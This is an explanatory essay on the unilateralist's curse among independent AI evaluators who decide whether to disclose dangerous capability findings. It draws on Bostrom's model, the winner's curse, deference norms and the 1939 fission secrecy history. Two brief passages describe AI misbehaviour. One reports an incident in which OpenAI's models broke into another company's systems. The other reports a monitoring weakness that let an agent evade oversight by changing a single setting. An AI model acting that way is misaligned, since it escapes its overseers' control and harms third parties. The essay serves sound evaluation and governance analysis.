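# The unilateralist's curse when many independent evaluators can disclose what an AI model can do

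## The argument and its mathematical model

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for harmful actions to happen too often when any one of several well-meaning agents can act alone. It occurs because the agent with the most favorable view of the action decides for the whole group. The problem arises in AI because many independent evaluators now test what AI models can do, and any of them can publish its findings.

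Suppose twenty teams test the same model, and each discovers that it can guide a novice through a hard step in making a dangerous pathogen. Nineteen teams think the result is too risky to publish. The twentieth thinks a public warning will do more good than harm, so it publishes. Although every team meant well, one team's decision was enough to make the result public against the judgment of the other nineteen.

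The term "evaluators" covers government institutes, firms, nonprofits, university groups and developers that test their own models. Each evaluator holds a capability finding, which is a result about what a model can do. The finding may be a bare statement that the model crossed some threshold, or it may include full methods and transcripts. Disclosure means passing any part of the finding to anyone outside the evaluator, whether the public, the developer or a government.

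*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) sets out the general argument. Its hypothetical examples have the same structure as the one above. In one, scientists accidentally create an airborne strain of HIV, and most of them want to keep quiet, but one mentions it at a conference. In another, each of twenty nations could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles, and nineteen decide against it, but one goes ahead.

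Bostrom and colleagues also give real cases. In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian grazier, imported a dozen or two European rabbits, which many other people could have done but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. In 1979 *The Progressive*, an American magazine, published an explanation of how the hydrogen bomb works, which its staff had pieced together. Probably only four governments knew the secret at the time, and all four had kept it. Bostrom and colleagues consider importing the rabbits a clear mistake but reserve judgment on publishing the bomb's mechanism.

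### How the model works

The model has N agents, each able to take the same action. The action's true value, V*, is its effect on the common good, which is the same whoever acts. V* is positive if the action makes the world better and negative if it makes the world worse. No agent knows V*. Each has only an estimate, equal to V* plus a random error d. The errors are independent, so one agent's error carries no information about another's. F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x. Each agent acts if its own estimate is above zero.

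Let V* be negative, so that nobody should act. An agent goes wrong only if its error is bigger than −V*, because only then does its estimate climb above zero. The chance of that is

p = 1 − F(−V*)

All N agents avoid the mistake with probability (1 − p)^N. One agent's mistake is enough for the action to happen, so the chance that it happens is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

In their worked cases, Bostrom and colleagues use normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. If a finding has V* = −1, the harm from publishing it is about as large as a typical error in judging it. For a single team p is then 15.9%, so a team working alone would correctly hold back more than five times in six. P rises to 49.9% with four such teams, 57.8% with five, 82.2% with ten and 96.8% with twenty. (Bostrom and colleagues say P crosses 50% at four agents, but it is a tenth of a point short.)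 P rises even though each team's judgment is as accurate as before, because the outcome depends on whichever team most overestimates the value of publishing, and with more teams that overestimate tends to be larger.

The chance of publication falls sharply as the harm grows. At V* = −2, at least one of five teams publishes 10.9% of the time and at least one of twenty 36.9% of the time, but at V* = −3 the chance is below 3% even with twenty teams. The curse is therefore strongest where reasonable people disagree about a finding and weak where nearly everyone can see that the finding is terrible. The expected loss, which is the harm multiplied by the chance of publication, is largest for moderately harmful findings. For five teams it is 0.42 at V* = −0.5, 0.58 at V* = −1 and 0.22 at V* = −2.

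In the model, the chance that a finding gets out depends on its harm relative to the spread of the evaluators' errors. If that spread doubles, a finding twice as harmful gets out just as often. This seems relevant to a young field in which nobody has much practice at predicting the effects of publication.

As the number of agents N grows, the probability P that at least one of them acts rises towards 1. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), a working-paper version of the argument, proves this in two lines and notes one exception. If errors have an upper limit and the harm exceeds it, no agent ever misjudges badly enough to act, however many agents there are.

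The naive rule works very well for useful actions, so nearly all its damage comes from harmful ones. At V* = +1, a finding stays unpublished only if every team underestimates it enough to withhold it, and with five teams the chance of that is about one in ten thousand.

### Why good intentions and unbiased judgment do not help

The curse arises in the model even though every agent wants the action only if it benefits everybody, and errors are symmetric around zero, so each agent is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. Selfishness and optimism would make matters worse, but they are separate problems. Bostrom and colleagues point out that even if agents lean towards caution, P still grows with N as long as a big enough mistake remains possible, though for some group sizes the caution and the curse may roughly cancel. The most important assumption is that agents' errors are independent,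 and shared errors would make the figures less severe.

Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at Atlantic Richfield, had already described the same arithmetic in the oil business in 1971. Economists call it the winner's curse. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, explains it with an auction for drilling rights to a tract that is worth the same to every company. Each company's experts estimate that worth. Their estimates are right on average, but some are far too high and some far too low. The company with the highest estimate tends to win, and so tends to pay too much. Thaler and Imas (2025), in *Economics anomalies are interesting to read about, but do they matter?*, note that the auctions a company wins are not a random sample of the auctions it enters.

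Thaler recounts how Max Bazerman and William Samuelson showed the effect in 48 sealed-bid auctions with business students in Boston. The students bid on jars of coins or of objects such as paper clips, and each jar was worth $8. Their mean estimate was only $5.13, but the mean winning bid was $10.01, because the highest bidder sets the price rather than the typical one. The average winner therefore lost about two dollars.

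An evaluator that publishes against the judgment of nineteen others is in the position of the winning bidder, although it wants to do good rather than get a bargain for itself. A bad publication also harms everybody, whereas a company that overpays loses its own money.

Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, seems to conflict with the curse. It holds that a larger group reaches a better collective judgment if its members err independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. Bostrom and colleagues call the curse the obverse of this theorem, because adding people improves the average estimate and worsens the highest one. With standard normal errors, the average of five estimates typically misses the true value by about 0.45, and the average of twenty by about 0.22. The highest of five estimates overshoots by 1.16 on average, and the highest of twenty by 1.87. Evaluators therefore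 have better information together than any one of them has, but if each acts alone, the highest estimate decides the outcome, which is about the worst way to use that information.

The unilateralist's curse is worse when actions are irreversible, but it also affects reversible ones. Agents may waste effort undoing each other's mistakes or keep reversing each other's decisions. Publication is nearly irreversible, because readers keep any copies they made even if the publisher takes the page down.

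### When any one agent can block

The curse also has a reverse form, the spoiler case, in which an action needs everyone's consent, so any one agent can block it. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate it with a Norse myth. The goddess of the underworld agreed to release the god Baldr if everything in the world wept for him. Everything did except one giantess, so Baldr was not released. Vetoes in the United Nations Security Council are a modern example, at least when they reflect an honest view of the common good rather than a national interest.

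The same mathematics applies, with the sign reversed, when disclosure requires unanimous consent. Suppose five evaluators agree to publish a finding only if all five consent, and the finding has V* = +1, so disclosure would do good, perhaps by prompting the developer to fix a dangerous flaw. Each evaluator has a 15.9% chance of wrongly judging the disclosure harmful, so the chance that at least one refuses and blocks it is 57.8%. This equals the chance that at least one of five evaluators, each free to act alone, would release a finding with V* = −1.

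One remedy for reckless publication is to give every party a veto, which would let the most pessimistic member decide for the group. In this example, that would stop nearly all harmful disclosures, but also more than half of the useful ones. The share of useful disclosures blocked would rise with each party that joined.

### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose the principle of conformity, which covers both cases. An agent who is acting for the common good, and who could undertake or spoil something alone, should become less likely to do so. The reduction should be large enough that, if everyone in such situations followed the principle, the surplus of bad actions (or bad vetoes) could be expected to disappear. The principle still allows agents to act alone, and it doesn't specify how they should make the reduction.

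"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" describes three ways for agents to avoid the curse: they can deliberate together, each can privately adjust its own estimate, or they can defer to a person or procedure regardless of their own beliefs.

In **collective deliberation**, the agents share their data and reasoning in the hope of resolving their disagreements. In the model, the best way to combine five equally good estimates is to average them. If the group acts only when the average is above zero, it releases a finding of V* = −1 1.3% of the time.

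Real groups will rarely manage to pool their information and reach agreement. Talking takes time, and the participants may not know that the others exist. An evaluator that finds something alarming often cannot tell who else has found it. Even people who have read the same files and argued for a week may disagree about whether a warning helps defenders more than attackers.

**Adjusting one's own estimate** requires no communication. The idea comes from auction theory, where a bidder who understands the winner's curse bids less than its own best estimate of the item's value. Economists call this bid shading. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The quest for the perfect auction* (2020) summarises the economist Robert Wilson's analysis of auctions in which the item has the same value to all bidders. In his analysis, rational bidders shade their bids more when the value is more uncertain,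 and those who know less than their rivals bid lower still or stay away.

The counterpart for an evaluator runs as follows. If another team is going to publish anyway, this team's choice makes no difference. Its choice matters only if everyone else stays silent. So it should ask what the finding is worth in that situation, where its own estimate is the highest of all and everybody else has looked and decided against. Writing "win" for being the agent whose decision settles the matter, the calculation is Bayes' rule:

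P(V* | win) = P(win | V*) × P(V*) / P(win)

Bostrom and colleagues turn this into a threshold rule, where each agent acts only if its estimate is above some number T. They assume that true values and errors both follow standard normal distributions. They also assume that all the agents know this, know how many of them there are, and use the same threshold. The best T is then 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four.

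With two agents, the threshold for acting is an estimate of 0.54. Since extreme values are rare, an agent with that estimate and no colleagues should expect a true value of about half as much, 0.27, and should go ahead. If the agent has a colleague who has seen independent evidence and reached an estimate below 0.54, accounting for this lowers the expected value to zero, and the agent should be indifferent. With four agents, there are three silent colleagues to account for, so the agent's own estimate has to be higher to outweigh them. With five agents, the threshold is about 1.13.

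*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a related point more forcefully by showing that the naive rule is not an equilibrium. An agent who knew that everyone else was following it would do better to stop. In the post's model, each scientist gets a private signal, "good" or "bad", about whether to publish. Suppose there are five scientists and each signal is right 75% of the time. A scientist with a good signal reasons that her choice matters only if the other four stay silent, and under the naive rule their silence means that all four got bad signals. One good signal against four bad ones leaves less than a 4% chance that publication is a good idea, so she should keep quiet.

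But if everyone reasons like that, everyone keeps quiet whatever their signal, and she learns nothing from the others' silence about what they saw. She may as well then trust her own signal and publish, which restarts the loop. Agents can avoid this loop by randomising. In one example from the post, with fifteen agents, signals that are 75% accurate, and equally bad mistakes in either direction, each agent with a good signal should publish with a probability of about 15%.

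Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proved more generally that if identical agents cannot communicate, the shared strategy that is best for the group is also one that no single agent can improve on by deviating.

When those fifteen agents behave naively, at least one releases a harmful paper 98.7% of the time. Optimal randomising cuts that to about 43%, but it leaves a useful paper unwritten about 18% of the time. A majority vote among the same fifteen agents does much better than even optimal individual reasoning, going wrong in either direction only 1.7% of the time.

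People also seem to be bad at correcting for the winner's curse. Thaler describes experiments by John Kagel and Dan Levin in which small groups of bidders made about 65% of the profit that rational bidding would have earned. Groups of six or seven lost 88 cents an auction, when theory predicted a $4.68 profit. Bidders became more aggressive as the group grew, although theory called for more caution. In a similar experiment, managers of construction firms, who bid against competitors for a living, did no better than students. In a different task with the same problem, only 5 of 69 business students learned to avoid it over twenty rounds with feedback.

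The evidence is mixed. The LessWrong post cites 2003 work by Hendricks and colleagues that found firms in US federal auctions bid quite rationally. Those firms had money at stake and could learn from past auctions. An evaluator deciding whether to publish has few past cases to study and often never learns whether it chose well. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people could do the full calculation in practice.

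**Moral deference.** Agents on this route keep their own opinions and give up the right to act on them. The slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought". A silly norm is enough to show why it works: only the tallest person able to act may decide, and everyone else stands aside. The group now makes mistakes exactly as often as one person does, because one person is deciding. Armstrong had noted that agents with different roles could plausibly do better than agents who all follow the same strategy, and this is about the simplest way to assign roles. Height is of course a stupid criterion, and nobody would accept it. Bostrom and colleagues offer three deference norms that people might accept:

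- Defer to existing institutions, such as laws or customs, where general deference to them would lift the curse.
- Promote a majority vote among those able to act, abide by the result, and encourage the others to do the same.
- Where no vote is possible, imagine one, and act only if you think the majority would be in favour.

An advantage of deferring to institutions is that they already exist and people already respect them. For example, scientific journals agreed in 2003 to screen papers for content open to misuse, although the agreement had no legal force. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, thinks that institutions already keep the curse manageable in many fields, though less so for new technologies. The norm fails where no suitable institution exists, and national laws don't solve the problem between nations. Agents can then try to create their own procedure.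 In 1974, American microbiologists paused recombinant DNA research until scientists could agree on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar the next February.

A vote works well because its result depends on the middle estimate rather than the extremes, but it is hard to decide who should vote. If only those able to act can vote, the voters may lean towards action. Some people never developed the ability precisely because they thought the project unwise. For example, an evaluator that refused, on safety grounds, to work on elicitation (the techniques for bringing out a model's full ability in a test) would have no finding to publish and so no vote. Bostrom and colleagues also see a case for excluding a party that wants a vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. They leave both questions open.

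Agents can hold an imagined vote without meeting if they can guess reasonably well what the others think. People tend to overestimate how widely others share their views, which makes the norm less effective. It still helps somewhat if the most enthusiastic agents realise that they are the most enthusiastic.

The table applies the different rules to five evaluators, with standard normal errors, for one harmful finding and one useful finding.

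| Rule | Harmful finding (V* = −1) gets out | Useful finding (V* = +1) gets out |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts alone on its own estimate | 57.8% | 99.99% |
| One designated decider | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| Each acts alone, with a threshold of 1.13 | about 8% | about 95% |
| Majority vote | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| Pool the estimates and act on the average | 1.3% | 98.7% |
| Everyone must consent | 0.01% | 42.2% |

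A single decider removes most of the harm caused by the naive rule, but ignores four of the five opinions and gets useful findings wrong as often as harmful ones. The private threshold does better on both kinds of finding, if people can apply it. Voting does better still and comes close to full pooling, though participants only have to say yes or no.

### Consulting others about a secret

Voting and pooling both require evaluators to talk to each other, but when a finding is dangerous, they may disagree about whether to discuss it at all. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) had already named the underlying problem, defining an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom distinguishes several kinds. The hazard can come from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or from a general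 idea without any details. Merely showing that something is possible sometimes helps others repeat it. Drawing attention to facts that are already public can also add to the risk, because someone who wants to do harm has many options and would like to know which of them work.

A capability finding can be hazardous in each of these ways. The transcripts and methods are data. The statement "this model can do it" is an idea, and it also directs attention to one model among many. An evaluator therefore cannot make a finding safe to discuss just by removing the details. Refusing to discuss it is also risky because, as Bostrom notes, an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may conclude that the secret is worth having.

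Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that sharing information, their first line of defence, is sometimes the action the group is trying to decide on. In an example from the 2013 version, a few HIV experts know how to make the virus airborne and would like a wider group to vote on whether to publish. Outsiders cannot judge the question without knowing the secret, but telling them would disclose it before they could vote.

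Bostrom and colleagues suggest a partial solution. The experts can imagine that the outsiders already know the secret, and ask whether a majority of them would vote to release it in the actual world, where few people know it. This keeps the secret safe, but it depends entirely on the experts' imagination, and an expert who is too optimistic about publication will probably imagine voters who are too optimistic as well.

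An agreed threshold avoids the problem because each evaluator can apply it without revealing anything, as long as it knows roughly how many others have the same finding. A designated decider avoids the problem only if the decider has already made the discovery independently. Otherwise, someone has to tell the decider, and the group must again choose whom to trust with the secret.

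## Whether AI evaluators fit the model

Developers do most of the testing of frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day. In its report series *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives outside assessors a supporting role, in which they confirm a developer's results or add independence and expertise.

Nine countries and the European Union belong to NAAIMES, a network of government evaluators. Its members include the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US government's evaluator, CAISI. Independent groups, such as the nonprofit METR, also evaluate models. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports since March 2023, twelve of them done in partnership with the developer. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, which are open-weight. Anyone can download and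 test them, so METR could evaluate them without the companies' involvement.

Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid doubts about the field's science and independence. *FLARE-AI* (2026) places evaluators on a spectrum from in-house teams through contractors to fully independent researchers, and argues that the independent ones bring more people, wider coverage and faster responses to new problems. But each new evaluator also adds one to N, which makes the curse worse.

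### What an evaluator can disclose

In the model, an agent either acts or does not. A real evaluator has more options because it can release some parts of a capability finding without the others. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), an early paper on testing for dangerous abilities, identifies four kinds of hazardous information: results, test datasets, elicitation techniques, and models that researchers deliberately trained to be dangerous. The table lists the parts an evaluator is most likely to hold.

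| Part of the finding | What it tells an honest reader | How it could help an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Statement that the model crossed a threshold | The model has the ability | Shows that the thing is possible and which model to try |
| Score | How strong the ability is | Allows a choice between models |
| Elicitation method | Whether the test was a fair one | Works on similar models |
| Test set | What exactly the evaluator measured | Serves as training data for another model |
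| Transcript | What the model actually did | May contain usable instructions |

A developer can release any of these, as well as the model itself. An outside evaluator that can use the model only through the developer's servers has its own prompts, scores and transcripts, but not the model. An outside evaluator of an open-weight model can also retrain it to bring out a dangerous ability, then keep or release the retrained version.

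Shevlane and colleagues suggested that developers could tell each other only that a model had passed some high threshold, and wait until deployment to share more. This would protect the methods but still reveal that the capability is achievable. They cite the remark that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible.

Current guidance takes a similar approach. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED), the Canadian AI Safety Institute tells evaluators to be open by default about a test's purpose, methods, settings and limits, and about their own conflicts of interest. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) calls the guidance a case for maximum transparency, but it also asks evaluators to consider withholding datasets with dangerous content, insights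 from adversarial testing that would help an attacker, and test questions that could leak into the training data of later models. Instead of releasing a dangerous dataset, an evaluator can describe how it built and checked the questions, and perhaps add harmless made-up examples.

The Canadian guidance also distinguishes three audiences. The public gets enough information to understand the result. Trusted bodies, such as governments, can receive more under suitable controls. The developer may need full details of a vulnerability to fix it. An evaluator could therefore give the developer or a government institute a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards, and give the public only a general description. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes similar tiers for licensed private evaluators. The company and an oversight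 body would get the full report, businesses using the model would get the relevant parts, and anonymized lessons would be shared more widely.

These options make the curse milder, because an evaluator that badly wants to warn people can publish the warning and withhold the method. They don't remove the curse, because each degree of disclosure has its own value V* and the model applies separately to each. Suppose a bare warning has V* = +1 and the elicitation method has V* = −2. With twenty independent evaluators, the warning is almost certain to come out, which is good, but the method also comes out 36.9% of the time. The Canadian guidance leaves each evaluator to judge what is too sensitive, so the public gets whatever the most permissive evaluator releases. Readers can also combine one evaluator's warning with another's method, even if each evaluator thought its own part was safe.

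### Aims, powers and consequences

Bostrom and colleagues assume that every agent wants the common good, but evaluators' interests are more varied. A developer may want to hide an embarrassing result or advertise an impressive one, and a university researcher gets credit for publishing first. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) warn in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that outside evaluators may soften their findings if they depend on the developer for future work. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but companies do give it access and free model usage. These interests add to the curse when they encourage publication and offset it when they encourage silence.

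Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that critics had attacked some outside evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. People who share that outlook probably fit the assumption of common aims better than most groups. They are also more likely to make the same mistakes, which matters for the next assumption.

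The assumption that each agent can act alone holds for only some findings. An evaluator of an open-weight model needs nobody's permission, but one working inside a company usually signs an agreement first. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026, investigating an incident in which OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems. Charnock and colleagues note that the terms let OpenAI redact any nonpublic information beyond an agreed description of the work. METR could, however, publish an earlier report on several developers without their approval.

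Evaluators also restrict themselves. METR has six levels of confidentiality, according to *How we protect confidential information* (2026), and at the strictest level only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with. Governments can restrict evaluators too, as the US did in 2026.

The number of evaluators who can disclose a finding on their own (N) therefore depends on the finding. In the model, if only two evaluators can test an unreleased model and publish freely, a harmful finding (V* = −1) is published 29.2% of the time, compared with 96.8% for twenty. If the developer can block publication, this is a spoiler case, and the more likely mistake is that a useful finding stays secret. Charnock and colleagues want developers to have only narrow redaction rights and evaluators to publish detailed reports at least quarterly. That would reduce the developer's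 power to block publication but increase the number of evaluators who can act alone. Agreements also bind organisations more firmly than individuals, and any employee who has seen a finding could leak it.

The model's last assumption, that disclosure has the same value whoever makes it, fits AI evaluators least well. A developer can fix a hosted AI model before announcing the flaw, whereas an outsider who publishes before the fix gives attackers a head start. A government institute's warning will get more attention than an unknown researcher's, from both defenders and attackers. So two evaluators can reach opposite decisions about the same finding and both be right. The model still applies to evaluators in similar positions, but some of the disagreement between a developer and an outside researcher comes from their different positions rather than from error.

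### When evaluators make the same mistakes

The figures so far treat evaluators' errors as independent. To see what happens when they are not, split each error d into a part c that all the evaluators share and a part e that belongs to one evaluator:

d = c + e

Give each part half the variance, so that a single evaluator is exactly as accurate as before and still wrongly favours publishing a finding with V* = −1 15.9% of the time. The chance that at least one of N evaluators publishes is now

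P = 1 − E[F((−V* − c) / √0.5)^N]

where F is the standard normal distribution and E means the average over all possible values of c. For twenty evaluators, P falls from 96.8% to about 65%, which is what about six independent evaluators would produce. Mistakes now come in clusters. Some harmful findings fool many evaluators at once, and others fool nobody. P still rises with N, but slowly, reaching about 84% with a hundred evaluators.

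An even split is only an illustration, but there are good reasons to expect the shared part to be large. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the government network for outside evaluators, tells most of them to start by surveying public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). It notes that testing software such as Inspect and Moonshot comes with many benchmarks installed. If a popular benchmark misses the hard step in some dangerous task, everyone who relies on it will misjudge the model in the same direction. The same happens if a developer has trained the model on the benchmark's questions, which inflates everyone's score. NAAIMES recommends varied test items, partly to reduce the effect of shared quirks on the results. Its advice covers automated tests, and evaluators probably differ more in work such as experiments with human volunteers.

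Evaluators also share threat models, which are accounts of who might misuse an ability and how. If they all believe that the main danger comes from novices, they may all judge it safe to publish a method only an expert could use. They would all be wrong if experts turned out to be the danger. Ideas like this spread easily in a small field. METR, for example, has worked with five developers, partners with UK AISI, gives technical help to the European AI Office and belongs to a US government consortium.

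Shared errors make acting alone less dangerous but voting much worse. With independent errors, a majority of twenty evaluators wrongly favours publishing the V* = −1 finding about 0.007% of the time. If half the error variance is shared, the rate rises to about 8%. Adding evaluators hardly helps, because voting averages out the private errors but not the shared one. Bostrom and colleagues say that voting reduces bias only if people's biases are at least partly independent.

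This suggests that an evaluator with different tests and a different threat model adds more to a vote than one more evaluator with the usual tests and threat model. It is also a reason not to press evaluators to agree before they have formed their own views.

### "Someone else will publish anyway"

An evaluator that has correctly judged a finding to be harmful may still see little point in keeping quiet. Take twenty independent evaluators and V* = −1 again. Each of the other nineteen stays silent with probability 84.1%, so the chance that all of them do is

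0.841^19 ≈ 3.8%

One evaluator's silence therefore changes the outcome only 3.8% of the time, because somebody else publishes in the other 96.2% of cases.

As in bid shading, an evaluator's choice matters only in the case where everyone else stays silent, and in that case publishing causes all of the harm. The expected effect of publishing is small if someone else will probably publish anyway, but it is still negative.

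The argument is dangerous because it makes abandoning restraint seem to do little harm. Publishing adds an expected harm of only 0.038 on a scale where the full harm is 1, so an evaluator that cares even slightly about credit, funding or influence may decide that these outweigh the harm. If all twenty evaluators reason this way, publication is certain.

Shared errors make little difference here. An evaluator that leans towards publishing has probably been misled by something that also misled others, so when half the variance in their errors is shared, the chance that all nineteen others stay silent is still only about 5%. An evaluator that can talk to the others can propose a vote instead.

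The unilateralist's curse model also leaves out time. If another evaluator will publish in six months, staying silent now still gives the developer six months to fix the problem. That delay could be most of what matters for a hosted model. It matters less for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded.

### Does society already suppress lone actors too much?

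Hornbein (2020), in *The unilateralist's "curse" is mostly good*, another LessWrong post, objects that people who act alone already face too much resistance from the urge to conform, loyalty to their group, and punishments that range from lost funding to prison. Hornbein's examples of people who did great good by acting alone include Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who promoted handwashing in hospitals. Hornbein argues that a general principle of conformity would slow progress almost everywhere. The post accepts that some subjects, such as weapons technology, call for caution, but Hornbein thinks the dangers there are already well understood and that well-meaning individuals acting alone are a minor factor. On this view, people who want others to hold back should argue from specific harms.

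Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this. It is not at all clear, they say, that following the principle of conformity would have done more good than harm in the past. Their hardest case is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents showing how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought leaking them would be wrong. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among those people, he would have kept quiet.

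They reply that successful rebels may be easier to remember than failed ones, and that Ellsberg could have imagined a wider electorate, including members of the public who would have wanted the truth. They add that the curse could have done good in the past by offsetting excessive respect for authority, but could do harm now that scientists win prizes for being first.

One commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argued that the model doesn't describe Ellsberg's situation, because many of the people who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed and so weren't judging the common good. The same could be true of a developer that hides a safety failure. The case for Ellsberg therefore supports publishing evidence of a developer's misconduct much more than it supports publishing instructions for making a pathogen.

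Hornbein's point about weapons seems hasty. Most of the expected loss comes from moderately harmful findings, and people disagree about how dangerous those are. The staff of *The Progressive* also meant well and acted alone.

The broader objection is right that existing pressures matter, because a confidentiality agreement or the fear of losing access works like a higher threshold for publishing. If that threshold is already too high, a principle of conformity would make things worse. This could happen with evaluators working inside a developer, but not with a researcher who has downloaded the model and signed no contract.

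Armstrong thinks institutions usually keep the curse manageable. In his example, a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should normally pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. He makes exceptions for rare disasters, which institutions have little practice in handling, for areas with weak regulation, and for new technologies. In 2016 he said future AI fell under all three exceptions.

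That still looks mostly right. Regulation has improved, and Charnock and colleagues point to a European code of practice that calls for independent evaluation and an Illinois law that requires annual audits. But those rules subject developers to scrutiny without requiring anyone else to check an evaluator's finding before it can do harm, as later trials check the chemist's.

### How much good disclosure does

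One argument for leaving evaluators free to publish is that publication warns people who can act on the danger. Shevlane and colleagues hoped that reports of worrying results would keep policymakers informed and help other developers avoid training risky systems.

Disclosure by independent evaluators also provides a check on developers. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes outside tests as additional evidence for claims about a model's abilities and safeguards. Such evidence is worth more if the evaluator can also report bad news. In March 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitored its internal AI agents and found several unknown weaknesses, including one that let an agent avoid monitoring by changing a single setting. Evaluators can also reveal how little they could check. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken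 state of government evals* (2026) reported that UK AISI could not verify the final version of that model's safeguards, which left the public relying on OpenAI's word.

The best evidence on whether companies respond is discouraging. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, examines 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, covering March 2023 to August 2026. Of the 1,120 findings they identified, 211 were adverse results about a named model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard. For 154 (86%) of the 179 that met their criteria for significant risk, the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response. They found some effect on policy for 40 of the 211, but only one case involved binding action.

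A company counted as responding only if it announced a particular fix and credited the finding for it. Companies that fixed problems quietly would count as not responding, so 86% is probably an overestimate of how often companies ignored a finding. The study also cannot show what companies would have done if evaluators had reported the same findings to them privately.

Even so, an evaluator should not assume that publishing a dangerous finding will get it fixed. If the fix is the main benefit it expects, the 86% figure should lower its estimate of V*. Private reporting is no more likely to lead to a fix, since a company can ignore a private finding more easily than a public one. An evaluator can often keep up the public pressure by publishing its conclusion and the date it told the developer, while withholding the method.

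## Asking others to hold back: nuclear fission in 1939 and GPT-2 in 2019

The simplest remedy for the curse is to ask everyone who could act alone not to do so. Physicists tried this in 1939 with measurements relevant to the atomic bomb, and OpenAI tried something similar in 2019 with its language model GPT-2.

### Szilard's appeal

In January 1939 news reached New York that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. If each split releases more than one new neutron on average, those neutrons can split more nuclei in a chain reaction, which might drive a power station or a bomb. Nobody yet knew whether fission released any neutrons, or how many.

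The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about chain reactions since 1933. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart (1976) pieced together what he did about them from the participants' letters, cables and later interviews. In 1935, Szilard suggested that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists found secrecy alien to science and thought his chain reaction wouldn't work. The mechanisms he had in mind at the time were indeed unworkable.

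In 1939 Leo Szilard tried to persuade Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to withhold findings on nuclear fission. Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" As Szilard remembered it, Fermi thought being cautious meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while he himself thought it meant assuming the worst.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a group in Paris. Szilard raised the possibility of bombs and of keeping results private, but asked for nothing definite, saying only that a cable might follow if the Americans agreed on any steps. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning his own work on fission but not secrecy. To the Paris group, Szilard seemed to speak only for himself, and Fermi seemed likely to publish first. No cable had come by mid-March, when Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski reported in *Nature* that fission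 releases neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Three days later Szilard and Edward Teller pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to go along with the majority and asked the journal to wait. He was following what is now called a deference norm.

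Then they heard about the French paper, and Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would settle whether a chain reaction was possible. He also thought that if the Americans stayed silent, Joliot would have to join them, because they could read his results while he could not read theirs. Fermi was not convinced, and they left the decision to George Pegram, a respected older physicist at Columbia.

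While Pegram was deciding, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Halban, whom he knew well, with a specific proposal. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals, which would hold them until it was safe to print. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would share the manuscripts with each other. This arrangement would let authors keep their claim to have been first.

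The plan quickly gained support. Two prominent British physicists backed it, and Niels Bohr went along with it despite his doubts. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington, which had also seen neutrons from uranium, promised to withhold future papers. By early April, the French were the main group that had not agreed.

### Why the Paris group published

The French replied around 5 April that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late. After one more exchange of cables, Joliot's final answer was to publish. On 7 April the group sent *Nature* an estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), and the journal printed it on 22 April.

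Weart found several reasons for the refusal. The French, like Fermi and Bohr, thought a bomb was many years away if it was possible at all, because the only design anyone had considered needed tons of natural uranium. They expected nuclear power much sooner and feared losing funding for it if others published first. Joliot believed in open, international science. The group also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees supported. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded them. They also expected that copies passed around four countries would reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.

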